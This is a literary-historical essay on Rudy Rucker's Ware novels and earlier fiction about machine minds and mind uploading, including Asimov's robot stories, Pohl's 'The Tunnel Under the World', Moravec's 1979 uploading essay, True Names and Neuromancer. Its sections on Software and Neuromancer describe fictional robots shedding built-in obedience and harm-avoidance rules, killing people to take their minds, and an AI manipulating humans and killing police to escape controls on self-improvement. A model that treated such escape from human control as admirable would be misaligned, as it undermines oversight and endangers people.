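# Rudy Rucker's Ware novels in the history of fiction about machine minds and mind uploading

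## Machine minds and mind transfer before Software (to 1979)

The Ware novels are four science fiction novels by the American mathematician and writer Rudy Rucker: *Software* (1982), *Wetware* (1988), *Freeware* (1997) and *Realware* (2000). They are about robots that evolve free of human control and people whose minds live on as copies taken from their brains.

A machine mind is a device or program that a story presents as thinking for itself. Uploading means copying or moving a person's mind from the brain into a computer or robot. Cyberpunk was a 1980s science fiction movement concerned with invasive technology and people at the margins of society. The singularity is the writer Vernor Vinge's term for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable.

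Rucker has claimed a first for *Software*. Judging that claim requires knowing what other writers had done with robots and recorded minds by the end of the 1970s. Until then, writers had mostly treated the two subjects separately.

### Asimov's robots and the Three Laws

Later writers of robot stories had either to imitate Isaac Asimov's or to break with them. From the early 1940s he gave his robots three built-in laws. A robot may not harm a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing. It must obey human orders, except where they conflict with the First Law. It must protect its own existence, except where that conflicts with either of the other two. Asimov credited John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding Science Fiction*, with first putting the laws into words, but Campbell said they were already in Asimov's stories.

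Asimov's laws of robotics ruled out the old plot in which a robot turns on its maker, so he had to find another source of trouble. The laws nearly always hold in his stories. Problems arise when two of them conflict in circumstances the designers never considered, and human specialists have to work out why a machine that cannot disobey is behaving oddly.

"Runaround", which *Astounding* published in March 1942, was the first story to state all three laws and is the clearest example of the method. Powell and Donovan, two engineers on Mercury, need selenium for the photocell banks that protect them from the Sun's heat. Donovan sends Speedy, an expensive new robot, to fetch some from a pool seventeen miles away. Hours later, Speedy is circling the pool and reciting Gilbert and Sullivan as though drunk.

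The explanation resembles a problem in mechanics. Donovan gave the order casually, so Speedy's Second Law drive to obey it is weak. Speedy was expensive, so the manufacturer strengthened his Third Law drive to protect himself. Something near the pool, apparently carbon monoxide from volcanic activity, threatens his metal body, and the threat grows as he approaches. The drive to obey stays constant, so he advances when he is far from the pool and retreats when he is close. He ends up running in a circle around the pool, at the distance where the two drives balance.

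Powell and Donovan try throwing oxalic acid, which gives off more carbon monoxide in the heat. That raises the danger to Speedy, but he only shifts to a new equilibrium. Powell then invokes the First Law, which outranks both drives, by walking so far into the sunlight that he will die without help. Speedy rescues him. The engineers then send the robot to a different pool with an order to bring back selenium whatever the risk, and he does.

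Asimov built varied plots on the Three Laws. In "Liar!" (1941), a telepathic robot tells people what they want to hear because it counts hurt feelings as harm. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), trouble starts when the military has part of the First Law removed from some robots. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the machines that run the world economy protect humanity as a whole by quietly overruling individuals. These machines come close to governing, but they do so in obedience to the First Law. Asimov's robots do not breed or redesign their own brains. Rucker's robots begin by discarding Asimov's laws, but a robot that could do that would spoil Asimov's puzzles, which depend on the reader trusting the rules.

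### Recorded minds in fiction

None of Asimov's robots in these stories had once been a person. Other writers put people inside machines, but several of the best-known cases are not uploading. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Upload* defines the term as the copying or transfer of a personality "to a sentient software representation". That definition excludes brain transplants. In Neil R. Jones's "The Jameson Satellite" (1931), aliens revive a dead professor's brain and install it in a metal body. In Charles L. Harness's *The Ring of Ritornel* (1968), parts of an unwilling man's brain are physically installed in a computer that makes music, so the encyclopedia classes it as a cyborg story.

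Arthur C. Clarke's *The City and the Stars* (1956) fails the definition in another way. The city of Diaspar keeps its citizens as patterns in a central computer and gives them new bodies at long intervals. In *Re: the upload meme in sf*, a post in a mailing-list discussion of who had used the idea first, the novelist and critic Damien Broderick (2002) rejected the novel as "just storing frozen patterns". The objection is fair, because nobody in Diaspar thinks or acts while in storage. Broderick preferred J. G. Ballard's "The Waiting Grounds" (1959), in which a race commits itself to electronic memory banks and then sheds its organic form to become radiating fields. But he added that Ballard mentions the prospect without building a plot on it.

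The earliest candidate for a story about real uploading, and the weakest, is *The Infinite Brain*, which Author Wars lists in *Science Wonder Stories* for May 1930 under the byline John C. Campbell (not the John W. Campbell who edited Asimov). It appears on lists of early uploading stories, but the first example in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction is "Ghost", from the May 1943 *Astounding*. The magazine credited "Ghost" to Henry Kuttner alone. The encyclopedia also names his wife, C. L. Moore, and Black Gate's *Henry Kuttner* notes that the couple claimed to have worked on all of each other's stories. "Ghost" is a kind of haunted-house story set at an Antarctic research station where the staff keep going mad. A suicidal man's final despair has impressed itself on a supercomputer, which broadcasts the emotion to whoever is on duty. The story is only a partial precedent for Rucker, because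 the man is dead and the machine has taken on his mood but perhaps not his whole personality.

Walter M. Miller Jr. went further in "Izzard and the Membrane", a novelette in the May 1951 issue of Astounding Science Fiction. An American scientist in Russian captivity works on a computer called Izzard, which can reproduce the mathematical function that defines an individual's consciousness. He describes his dead wife, and Izzard searches through possible patterns until her consciousness appears in its circuits. He also acquires a duplicate of himself inside the machine. Miller's characters do survive, though nobody scans their brains.

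Frederik Pohl's *The Tunnel Under the World* (1955) builds its whole plot on copied minds. Guy Burckhardt, an office worker in Tylerton, wakes every morning from a dream of an explosion to find that it is June 15th again. Copied experts run the local chemical plant, where Pohl first introduces the technique. Technicians strap down a master petroleum chemist, probe his brain with electronic needles, turn the patterns into charts and sine waves, and imprint those waves on a robot computer. The copy never tires, and the technicians can make a thousand of them.

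Burckhardt learns that an advertising man named Dorchin has done much the same to the town. The plant had exploded and killed about 21,000 people. Dorchin copied the patterns from their dead brains into miniature robots with their faces, and put the robots in a model town on a table top. He tries out advertising campaigns on them by day, and his maintenance crews erase the day from their memories at night so that one test doesn't affect the next. Some houses are empty because the blast left nothing of their occupants' brains to copy.

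Pohl gives two answers on survival. One of Dorchin's employees, who goes by April Horn, chose the change. She was nearly sixty and unhappy with her looks, and she now lives in a young robot body while her own sleeps elsewhere. She could return to it but never does. Burckhardt had no choice, and April Horn tells him that he is a robot and that he is dead. Yet he remembers his wife, is frightened, and would rather be destroyed than adjusted. The reader has followed his thoughts from the opening pages and has little reason to doubt that he is conscious. April Horn explains that "the dead can't say no", and this legal convenience is what matters to Dorchin.

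Pohl put a copied human mind into a robot body in this story, so Rucker was not the first to do so in 1982. Pohl describes the copying in a few sentences and spends the rest of the story on the horror of being owned and reset. He does not defend the process, and Burckhardt never gets the chance to decide whether he minds being a copy.

In the 1960s the idea took several forms. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes Cordwainer Smith's "Think Blue, Count Two" (1963) as a story in which several human personalities are imprinted on a computer built around a preserved mouse brain. When a character asks whether the brain is dead, the reply is "No. Yes. Of course not. What do you mean? Who knows?" In Philip E. High's "Point of No Return", from the same year, soldiers who operate weapons by remote control accidentally transfer their minds into the machines. Daniel F. Galouye's *Simulacron-3*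 (1964) borrows the market research from Pohl's story and sets it in a simulated city with conscious inhabitants. These inhabitants began as simulations, so they are machine minds rather than uploads.

Roger Zelazny's *Lord of Light* (1967) often appears among the early examples. The crew of a colony ship have set themselves up as Hindu gods, and their machines move a mind out of an ageing body into a fresh one. The person plainly survives, but in a living body. The exception is the hero, Sam, whose enemies project his mind into a magnetic cloud around the planet, where it stays until his allies return it to a body. No computer runs his mind there, so the novel is a borderline example. According to the usual summary of *Detta är verkligheten* ("This Is Reality", 1968), by the Swedish philosopher Bertil Mårtensson, people live on in an uploaded state as a remedy for overpopulation and believe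 that they are still leading ordinary lives. If that summary is right, the book is a better example than Zelazny's.

Pohl returned to the theme in "The Schematic Man" (*Playboy*, January 1969), whose protagonist encodes himself as a computer program. Of these stories, it is the closest to the encyclopedia's definition, because a person becomes software without a robot body or a dead town being involved. The encyclopedia lists four more titles from the 1970s: James Blish's *Midsummer Century* (1972), Chris Boyce's *Catchworld* (1975), Joan D. Vinge's "Fireship" (1978) and John Crowley's *Engine Summer* (1979). Crowley's hero ends up in a recording device, as an exemplary life that other people can experience. By then uploading was a known but still occasional device in science fiction, and writers tended to take the machinery for granted.

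### Moravec's procedure

The fullest account of the machinery came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) while he was a doctoral student at Stanford, working on a vehicle that navigated by television camera. He dated the first version July 1976. According to Moravec's own list of *Publications*, *Analog* (formerly *Astounding*) printed the essay in February 1979, on pages 59 to 84, so it reached science fiction readers about three years before *Software*.

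Most of the essay is an argument about computing power. Moravec measures a device's power by how unpredictably it can change state. If it can move to any of N equally likely next states in time t, its compute power is log₂ N / t, in bits per second. He assumes that a brain has 40 billion neurons and that each can switch between firing and not firing a thousand times a second, which gives 40 × 10¹² bits per second. The figure for the PDP-10, the standard computer of artificial intelligence laboratories, is about 10⁷. He finds a similar gap in a separate estimate based on vision. He estimates that the visual system performs 10,000 simple operations a second on a million-point image, while the PDP-10 takes 160 seconds to perform one, a ratio of 1.6 million. The neuron model is crude, and Moravec admits that his assumptions are "not unassailable", but he needed only a rough size for the gap.

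He then estimates the cost of a machine that could match a human being. A machine a little weaker than the PDP-10 cost about $1,000 in quantity, so a million dollars bought a thousand of them. If costs fell a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five, then within ten years the same money would buy the equivalent of a million such machines, enough to match a human being. After another fifteen years, such a mind would cost as much as a pocket calculator.

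Moravec also expected better components, such as superconducting circuits known as Josephson junctions, which work at 4 kelvin, just above absolute zero, and switch in a hundred-billionth of a second. He put their energy efficiency at a thousand times that of neurons. On Earth, the refrigerator would use a hundred times as much energy as the circuits, which would cancel most of this advantage. But he took the background temperature of the universe to be about 4 kelvin too, so the refrigerator might eventually become unnecessary in space.

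Space matters to him for economic reasons too. Machines need no air, gravity or decorated living quarters. They can turn lunar material into orbiting factories that multiply much faster than human colonies, and they can work as engineers on their own successors. Communities with more machines per person would outgrow the others, and humans would become "a parasitic drag". He concludes that a descendant of human culture, but not of human genes, eventually "inherits the universe". He doesn't consider this a great loss, because the machines would probably take the information in human minds and genes with them, and because a culture that held itself back would sooner or later meet a disaster it could not handle.

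Moravec offers mind transfer as an alternative for "the egomaniacs among us", people who would rather keep up with the machines than be remembered. He dismisses genetic engineering as building robots out of protein. In a companion essay, *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), he also rejects transplanting the brain into a manufactured body. The new body would suit its surroundings better, but the brain's intelligence would stay fixed and the machines would still surpass it.

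In his own procedure, the patient lies fully conscious in an operating theatre, beside a computer powerful enough to match a human mind but with no program to run. A surgeon, probably itself a machine, opens the skull and examines a clump of about 100 neurons near the surface without damaging them. It writes a program that simulates the clump and runs it on a small part of the computer. Fine wires supply the simulation with the same inputs the neurons receive, and the surgeon and patient compare the results. The surgeon then places tiny relays between the clump and the rest of the brain, and gives the patient a button that switches from the neurons to the simulation. The patient presses it, releases it, and presses it again. If nothing seems different, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the clump and moves on to the next. When the skull is empty, the patient has not lost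 consciousness, or even a train of thought. The surgeon then disconnects the old body.

The procedure is persuasive because its steps are small. There is no moment at which the patient dies, and most people would find it odd to say that the loss of one particular clump made the difference. But the button is less decisive than it looks, because the patient's report depends on the signals the simulation passes to the rest of the brain. If those signals are right, the patient will report "no difference" whether or not anything has gone missing from the experience. The test shows that the replacement works, but whether that is enough for the person to survive depends on what a person is. Moravec takes for granted the view he later named pattern identity, that a person is the pattern and process in the brain, not the matter that carries it.

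He accepts what follows from that view more readily than most of the fiction writers had. The patient, now a program, can run a thousand times faster. It can be copied into a second machine, or a thousand, and every copy is a thinking, feeling version of the same person. A recording on magnetic tape serves as a backup, and anyone restored from it loses only the memories made since the last copy. A mind can travel to the Moon by radio and wake in a waiting computer while the original is shut down, then return with its lunar memories. If the original stays awake, there are two people, each with a different account of the trip. These later copies lack the gradual continuity of the surgery, and he gives readers who accepted the surgery because consciousness never lapsed no separate reason to believe that a copy restored from tape is the same person.

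Moravec then supposes that memories can be merged, first between two copies of one person and later between different people. Somebody else will usually have better skills than one's own, so the temptation to swap them in would be overwhelming most of the time. He expects "a gradual erosion of individuality" and the formation of a community mind, which might also include dolphins, whales and perhaps giant squid. People who escaped death by this route would, in the long run, keep little of their separate identities.

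## Software: robots that escape Asimov's laws and a mind taken from its brain

Moravec expected the benefits of a community mind to tempt people into gradually joining it. In *Software*, the first of the four novels in Rucker's (2010) *The Ware Tetralogy*, machines on the Moon want a similar merger, and some of them have people killed to bring it about.

In 2020, Cobb Anderson, a seventy-year-old roboticist, lives in a beach cottage in Florida, a state the government has handed over to old people. He drinks, his second-hand heart is failing, and he is terrified of dying. He created the boppers, robots that reproduce and evolve. They have thrown off human control and built a city on the Moon, where they grow human organs in tanks and sell them to Earth. One evening a robot with Cobb's own face walks up to him on the beach, gives him $25,000 and tells him the boppers will make him immortal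 if he flies to the Moon.

Cobb takes along Sta-Hi Mooney, a young taxi driver who is rarely sober. Another robot replaces Sta-Hi at home, where his father mistakes it for his son and is delighted at how well he has turned out. On the Moon they meet Ralph Numbers, a metal box with five arms and caterpillar treads, who was the first bopper to disobey a human.

### How the boppers got free

The designers of the first boppers tried to build in what Ralph calls the Asimov priorities: "Protect humans, Obey humans, Protect yourself." The list is blunter than Asimov's Three Laws because it drops the clauses about exceptions and relies on the order of the items to show which takes precedence. When Ralph recalls the list a few chapters later, the last item has become "To protect robots", which would cover all robots and not just the one following the rule, but Rucker doesn't develop the change. Ralph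 takes the list to mean humans first and robots last, and the boppers see every human as a former slave owner.

In the boppers' museum, a hologram of the logician Kurt Gödel explains that the human mind cannot formulate all of its own mathematical intuitions, but that a machine equal to those intuitions might still exist, and people might even discover one. Cobb had concluded from this argument that humans could never design a robot as intelligent as themselves, though such robots were possible. In 1980 he found a way to create free robots anyway, by letting them evolve. He stretches Gödel's point a long way, from mathematics to intelligence in general, but his plan doesn't really depend on it. In a recording in the same museum, he gives the simpler reason that a bopper's program is too complicated for anyone to write.

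He started with software. He ran thousands of simple programs on a bank of computers, tested their fitness and erased the weaker ones. He occasionally made random changes to the survivors, and he let pairs of programs merge, as a sort of sexual reproduction. After fifteen years of this, in 1995, Ralph and twelve other self-reproducing robots began life on the Sea of Tranquility.

On the Moon, selection began to act on physical robots, called boppers. A bopper's body lasts ten months. In that time the bopper has to earn enough parts to build a copy of itself, called a scion, which takes over its program. Parts are scarce and prices keep rising, so the weak die out. Once a month every bopper must plug into a machine called the One, which many of them revere as a kind of god. The One is a cosmic-ray counter that Cobb installed to flip bits in their programs at random.

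*SOFTWARE: A.I.*, a short critical note signed SC, compares this scheme to genetic algorithms, which programmers use on unwieldy problems, and calls it plausible. It also points out that William Gibson deliberately left unclear how Wintermute, the artificial intelligence in *Neuromancer*, was made, while Rucker was willing to explain how his machine minds came about. That is fair, but Ralph rebelled in 2001, only about seven ten-month generations after the thirteen robots arrived. Natural selection could not do much with so few robots in so short a time, so Cobb's fifteen years of software breeding and the monthly scrambling by the One must account for most of the result.

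Ralph became the first free robot by chance. After an unusually long session with the One, he found that he could refuse an order. He then taught the other boppers to reprogram themselves.

Cobb had hoped for this. He didn't know which robot would break loose, but he was fairly sure that one would within a few years, and he tells Ralph, "I didn't want to father a race of slaves." When the government tried him for treason, he argued that nobody could control a process that evolved at random. The prosecutor had a good answer. Cobb had managed to give the boppers one command that they could never alter, the command to keep plugging into the One. Presumably he could have made the Asimov priorities just as permanent, and he had left them open to mutation. The prosecutor asked for the death penalty but could not prove the charge, and Cobb lost only his job and his money. (A timeline that Rucker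 drew up in *Notes for FREEWARE* has the court convict him.)

Asimov's puzzles depend on the laws holding, but Rucker treats the laws as a few lines in a program that changes every month, inside machines that compete for the means to stay alive. A rule that puts a robot's own survival last is a handicap in that competition, and sooner or later some robot will lose the rule. The boppers call this freedom, and Rucker plainly sympathises. Weidenbaum (2026), in *OMAC YOUR ENTHUSIASM (14)*, considers "rise and liberation" the concern of the whole series.

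That liberation harms human beings. The boppers now protect or obey people only for a fee, and they charge Earth high prices for organs. Some of them also have people murdered to collect their minds, which Asimov's First Law would have prevented. They employ a Florida gang called the Little Kidders, who appear to eat their victims' brains for pleasure, while a robot member secretly records the contents with equipment in his chest. Sta-Hi has escaped the gang by luck. By the time he returns from the Moon, the boppers have a couple of hundred people on tape, and only a few of them have new bodies.

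The collectors are the big boppers, machines the size of a building or a spaceship. They include GAX, a chip factory; TEX, which runs the organ tanks; and MEX, the museum. They treat smaller boppers much as they treat people. GAX locks out its workers and offers to take them back only if they let it absorb their minds and use their bodies as remote-controlled tools. A bopper without work can't buy parts for a scion, so a worker who refuses may die. A digging robot named Wagstaff leads a revolt, and Sta-Hi, who has blundered into the fighting, blows GAX up.

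Ralph at first thinks the big boppers are the next step in evolution, and only later that they threaten the anarchy he fought for. While he is still helping them with Cobb, one of their machines seizes him and copies his mind too. The process that freed the boppers from their makers has also produced boppers powerful enough to absorb the others.

### The brain and the ice-cream truck

Cobb agrees to the operation knowing what it involves. Sta-Hi has warned him that there is no immortality drug, and Cobb gets Ralph to admit it. Cobb sums up his decision as "I'm committing suicide to keep from getting killed". While he and Ralph rest in a tunnel, Ralph explains the method.

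The boppers could copy another bopper by plugging a cable into the right socket and reading out everything. A human brain keeps its information in several forms, so they have to read it in several ways. They begin with a holographic EEG, a three-dimensional map of the brain's electrical activity, which they can take without opening the skull. To get the memories, they extract RNA from the tissue and analyse it by gas spectroscopy and X-ray crystallography. They also cut the brain into very thin slices to map the connections between neurons, and by the end nothing usable remains of the original.

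Through a window, Sta-Hi sees that a surgical machine called a nursie, a soft pod with twelve metal arms, has opened Cobb's chest. Ralph lifts out the brain and drops it into something like a bread slicer attached to an X-ray machine. The nursie plants the other organs in a tank to seed new crops, but inspects the second-hand heart and throws it away.

Moravec's patient stays awake and exchanges observations with the surgeon. Cobb's operation looks like butchery from the outside, but Rucker tells the next chapter from Cobb's point of view, and there Cobb "never had the feeling of really losing consciousness". He does lose the ability to tell things apart, such as his right hand from his left or the past from the future. He doesn't know whether he has answered the voice that keeps calling his name, and he is surprised to find himself still thinking.

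Then Cobb is in Florida, buying an ice-cream. The robot double has spent the past week in his cottage, running on a simple program, and a neighbour called Annie has moved in with it. Cobb remembers that week only as he might remember a film. He drinks two bottles of sherry but fails to get drunk. He then feels an urge to claw at his chest, where he finds a small door with a food compartment behind it. The big boppers have scratched a letter on the inside of the door, welcoming him to his new hardware. He must recharge twice a year through a socket in his left heel. He also has a library of subroutines, one of which makes him drunk by measured steps if he breathes in through his left nostril.

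The letter also warns him to stay away from electromagnetic shielding, because part of his mind runs on a supercooled processor somewhere else. Cobb works out that the processor is in an ice-cream truck that has been cruising past his cottage. In the truck's freezer is a big bopper called Mr. Frostee, which runs the pattern of Cobb's mind and drives the robot body by radio.

Rucker writes, "Everything was working perfectly, according to plan. For some reason this made Cobb angry." Cobb says, "Immortality, my ass," and kicks the bathroom door. His foot goes through it. He feels wholly present in the bathroom but knows that his brain is in a truck.

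Cobb soon starts to enjoy the arrangement, but he has good reason to be uneasy about it. If the truck runs out of fuel or its refrigerator breaks down, he will die. He also depends on Mr. Frostee's goodwill. Mr. Frostee assures him that he has free will, since nobody knows how to edit a human mind piece by piece, but also tells him he is "just a pattern in my circuits". When they disagree about whether to kill Sta-Hi, Mr. Frostee shuts Cobb out and picks up a knife with the hand they share. Pohl's Burckhardt belonged to an advertising man who had copied him without asking. Cobb also ends up as part of somebody else's property, although he gave his consent.

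### Whether Cobb survives

Ralph is sure that Cobb will survive the transfer. He has moved into new bodies thirty-six times, and he tells Wagstaff that "the pattern is all that counts", the view Moravec later named pattern identity. Misty, a stewardess on the flight to the Moon, agrees. She is a robot run by the spaceship's computer, with the mind of a young woman the Little Kidders killed. She asks Sta-Hi to think of her as a person.

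Rucker casts doubt on Ralph's certainty early in the novel. On the way home from his argument with Wagstaff, Ralph loses the parasol that keeps the sun off him, and his circuits begin to melt. A friend has recorded his memories and will rebuild him, so he will lose only a few hours. As his time runs out, he wonders whether the rebuilt Ralph's consciousness will be the same one, and he clings to the one he has. The new Ralph remembers none of this, so he can go on believing that nothing important was lost.

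Sta-Hi makes the most direct argument that Cobb has not survived. Late in the book he finds Cobb, in a second robot body, running a religious cult from an abandoned aquarium. Cobb says he has the same memories, habits and feelings as before, and asks who else he could be. Sta-Hi answers that Cobb Anderson is dead, because he saw him die. He says a person has a soul or a consciousness that no program can contain.

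Cobb replies that the program doesn't need to contain consciousness, because consciousness is simply existence, which is everywhere. A person is therefore "hardware plus software plus existence". He adds that possible existence is as good as actual existence. Sta-Hi's father had died when Cobb blew up his own first robot body to avoid arrest, but by Cobb's reasoning the father still exists as a mathematical possibility.

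This argument proves far too much. If a possible pattern were as good as a running one, the boppers would have had no need to copy Cobb, and killing people would not harm them. Cobb doesn't live by the doctrine either. When Sta-Hi rams the truck with his taxi, its insulation splits and warmth begins to leak in. With perhaps thirty seconds left, Cobb asks whether there is another copy of him on the Moon. "I don't know," says Mr. Frostee. "What's the difference?" The book shows neither of them again. The reader has been inside the copy's thoughts for half the novel and can hardly doubt that it is conscious, but Rucker leaves open whether it was ever the same person as the original Cobb.

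### Where Rucker says the idea came from

Cobb's sermon is close to what Rucker was thinking in the 1970s. Rucker uses the term "software immortality" for surviving death as a copied pattern of information. In *Rudy Predicted Software Immortality*, a blog post written after ChatGPT appeared, he says he developed the idea while writing a doctoral thesis on mathematical logic at Rutgers University and talking with Gödel at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

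The last of these conversations took place by telephone in March 1977. Rucker had been wondering what a machine would lack if it could imitate everything a person does, internally as well as externally. He counted the body and brain as hardware, and habits, knowledge and self-image as software. It seemed to him that, besides these, such a system needed only to exist in order to be alive, and that consciousness might be nothing more than existence. He asked Gödel whether there was a single Mind behind everything in the world. Gödel said yes, and that this Mind exists independently of its individual properties. When Rucker asked whether it was everywhere, and not just in people's brains, Gödel replied, "Of course. This is the basic mystic teaching."

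In that exchange Gödel endorsed a form of mysticism and said nothing about copying people. Rucker himself made the step from a universal Mind to a resurrected Cobb, and it is shaky. If the same consciousness is present in everything, it can't be what makes one particular robot Cobb Anderson. Only the memories and habits could do that, and Sta-Hi complains that they are not enough.

Rucker wrote the novel in Heidelberg, where he held a research grant from 1978 to 1980. In *Psipunk*, a talk he gave in Amsterdam and San Francisco, Rucker (2007) dated the writing to 1979 and 1980. He said that the distinction between hardware and software was then so new that it took him nearly a year to get used to thinking of a mind in those terms. At the time, he could not imagine a computer small enough to fit in a robot's head and still hold a person, so he put the computer in a truck that follows the robot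 around.

These recollections date from decades later and are not always accurate about the book. In the 2007 talk, Rucker said a gang of "biker-type androids" eats the hero's brain. In the novel, the nursie and Ralph take Cobb's brain on the Moon, and the gang, most of whom are human, nearly eats Sta-Hi's. Rucker's web page for *The Ware Tetralogy* has a summary similar to the talk's, in which the robots make their creator immortal by eating his brain.

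### Was he first?

In 2007 Rucker, citing Wikipedia, named three earlier works about uploading: Zelazny's *Lord of Light*, Mårtensson's *Detta är verkligheten*, and Pohl's Heechee series, in which, he said, the mind of the hero's wife lives in a mainframe computer. He dated the series to 1977, when it began, though that upload may have appeared later. He thought he "really was the first to write novels in which" a mind is put into a machine with a body in the real world.

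Pohl's 1955 short story "The Tunnel Under the World", which Rucker did not mention, had already put a whole town's copied minds into robots. Rucker's claim may still hold if "novels" is taken strictly, but it fails as a claim about the idea. Pohl's robots even fit Rucker's description better than Cobb does. Rucker spoke of a mind uploaded into "an individual microcomputer" that operates a body, but Cobb's mind never enters his robot and stays in the truck, on a computer that belongs to someone else.

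In the later blog post, Rucker makes a broader and vaguer claim that no earlier writer had handled the subject "in a semi-realistic way that matches our current technology". He insists that the idea was not circulating at the time, and he complains that popular articles seldom give him credit.

Rucker can't have been the first to write realistically about software immortality unless he means only fiction. *Analog* printed Moravec's essay in February 1979, while Rucker was in Heidelberg and three years before *Software* came out. The essay described the idea, though not under that name, with a step-by-step operation and an estimate of the computing power required.

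The claim is stronger within fiction. Pohl mentions electronic needles and charts of sine waves, and most of the writers who followed him explained less. Rucker explains what kinds of information a brain holds, how the boppers extract each kind, why the brain can't survive the process, and what sort of computer runs the result. Some of the science is wrong. The theory that RNA stores memories never became established, and Rucker gives the temperature of liquid oxygen as 10 kelvin, at which oxygen is solid. But a "semi-realistic" account can contain a few mistakes, and none of the earlier stories in the previous section goes into this much detail about reading a brain.

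The phrase about "current technology" is harder to defend, because nobody can yet copy a mind out of a brain. Rucker is referring to the lifebox, his name for a searchable, talking database of one person's memories and words, which he believes language models are bringing closer. He describes it as a much weaker form of copying than the one in *Software*, where the copy comes from slicing Cobb's brain rather than from his own account of his life. Rucker thinks he coined the word in a 1986 story, "Soft Death", and if he predicted chatbots that talk like a particular person, he did so in that story.

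*Software* and Moravec's essay both have self-reproducing machines that work with lunar material, minds that travel by radio, and a future in which separate minds merge. Both also use supercooled Josephson junctions, which in Ralph's case fail above 10 kelvin. Despite these similarities, there is no evidence that Rucker had read the essay. He doesn't mention Moravec in the 2007 talk, and he traces the idea to Gödel and to the distinction between hardware and software. Engineers were already discussing Josephson junctions as computer parts in the 1970s, so Rucker and Moravec could have come across them separately.

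The two writers also differ on the points that matter most to them. Moravec's machines improve because they are good engineers, while Rucker's improve because cosmic rays scramble their programs and the failures die. Moravec designed his operation so that the patient would never have reason to be afraid, but Rucker makes his frightening by having Sta-Hi watch it through a window.

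## True Names, Neuromancer and the later Ware novels, 1981 to 2000

Rucker's robots have to slice up Cobb's brain to copy him. In *True Names* (1981), a novella by the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, an old woman moves into a computer network without surgery, by writing programs to do whatever her brain can no longer do. Rucker finished *Software* in the summer of 1980, before *True Names* was published, and *True Names* came out before *Software* did, so neither writer could have drawn on the other's published book.

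### True Names

Vinge's hackers connect to a worldwide network through terminals that read and induce brain waves. They experience the network as a shared dream, the Other Plane, in which they wear disguises and call themselves warlocks. A warlock's true name is his legal identity, and anyone who learns it can use it to coerce him. Government agents learn that the warlock Mr. Slippery is Roger Pollack and force him to hunt for the Mailman, a newcomer who is recruiting other hackers.

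In Vinge's *True Names* (1981), hackers visit a virtual world called the Other Plane from their own homes. Stewart Brand, in MIT Technology Review's *Vinge's Singular Vision* (2006), calls it the earliest immersive virtual world in fiction, but Galouye's characters had already entered a simulated city in *Simulacron-3* (1964), although that city was a research project.

SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* describes the Mailman as a "possibly paranormal (or demented) colleague", which is roughly how the warlocks see him. He never talks to them live, and his answers arrive after long delays. Pollack's ally Erythrina eventually works out that the Mailman is a program the National Security Agency wrote to protect its systems. It replies slowly because it can pass for a person only if it has plenty of time to compose each answer. The agency dropped the project but forgot to switch off one copy,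 which grew as the network grew. Vinge's machine mind therefore gets loose by accident, whereas Cobb planned for his robots to go free.

To beat the Mailman, Pollack and Erythrina seize so much of the network's computing power that they can perceive and control much of the world. They could keep this power, but they give it up. Pollack later visits Erythrina at home and finds an old woman, Debby Charteris, who is going senile. She tells him that she transfers a little more of herself into the network each time she enters it, and that what she has transferred will still be her when her body dies.

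She performs the procedure on herself, and nobody else owns the result. Cobb lacks this independence. In his 2010 afterword to the Ware novels, Rucker calls the brain in the truck a symbol of an organisation with complete control over its agents.

### Neuromancer

According to *The Body Project* (Dag, 2020), most writers and critics agree that William Gibson's first novel, *Neuromancer* (1984), brought cyberpunk to the public. One of its main characters is McCoy Pauley, a dead hacker who would rather not exist. He was known as the Dixie Flatline because he had once survived brain death after an encounter with an artificial intelligence. A media company keeps a recording of him in its vault. The hacker Case and his partners steal it because they need Pauley's skills for a break-in.

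Gibson calls the recording a construct. It is stored in read-only memory, so it can't keep new memories by itself. When Case unplugs it and plugs it in again, it has forgotten their last conversation, and he has to connect it to extra memory before it can remember one session in the next. It has Pauley's expertise, jokes and reflexes. It knows that it is dead, and it tells Case that what bothers it is that nothing does. In return for its help, it asks only that Case erase it when the job is over. On the last page Case hears its peculiar laugh somewhere close by, so it may not have been erased.

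Rucker had already described a failure of this kind in *Software*. Filthy Phil, the robot who leads the Little Kidders, began as a recording of a human welder. One of the big boppers put the recording in charge of a repair robot, and the personality "flattened out to that of an affectless killer", though Phil remained a good mechanic. Mr. Frostee tells Cobb that a human mind is a single whole, and that anyone who tries to pick out the useful parts gets "a boring bundle of reflexes", a phrase that could also describe the Flatline.

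Gibson also imagines a recording that might be a whole person. Case's murdered girlfriend, Linda Lee, turns up on a beach inside Neuromancer, the artificial intelligence the book is named after. She can remember and change. Neuromancer tells Case that it doesn't know her thoughts and that to live there is to live, but Case chooses to leave.

| Copied mind | Where it runs | How it got there | Body | Who controls it |
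|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erythrina, *True Names* (1981) | Computers across a worldwide network | She writes programs to replace her failing faculties | Her own, until it dies | She does |
| Cobb, *Software* (1982) | A supercooled computer in a truck | Robots slice up and analyse his brain | A robot double, driven by radio | Mr. Frostee, who can shut him out |
| Dixie Flatline, *Neuromancer* (1984) | Read-only memory plugged into a hacker's equipment | A recording from before his death | None | Whoever has the recording |

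Neuromancer's twin, Wintermute, is behind the break-in. One wealthy family owns both machines, and a member of that family built into Wintermute a compulsion to unite with Neuromancer. A physical lock and a password that Wintermute cannot know keep the two apart, so it has to hire and manipulate people to open the lock and get the password. This is illegal, and an international force called the Turing police exists to stop any artificial intelligence from making itself smarter. The Flatline explains that every such machine has a weapon wired to it in case it tries. When Turing agents arrest Case, Wintermute uses nearby machines to kill them. The merger succeeds, and the new mind is, in effect, the whole network. It has already detected another of its kind in the Centauri system, and it tells Case that human life will go on much as before.

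The big boppers in *Software* want a far larger union than Wintermute does in *Neuromancer*. Mr. Frostee describes it as "a single great mind stretching from person to person all over the world". He thinks simple beings must keep merging into higher ones, and that this brings them closer to the One, the boppers' god. Wintermute kills people who get in its way, but it needs to merge only with its twin, and afterwards it leaves everybody else's mind alone. Mr. Frostee needs people's minds, and he tells Cobb that the boppers have to collect human software because no program they can write and control behaves like it.

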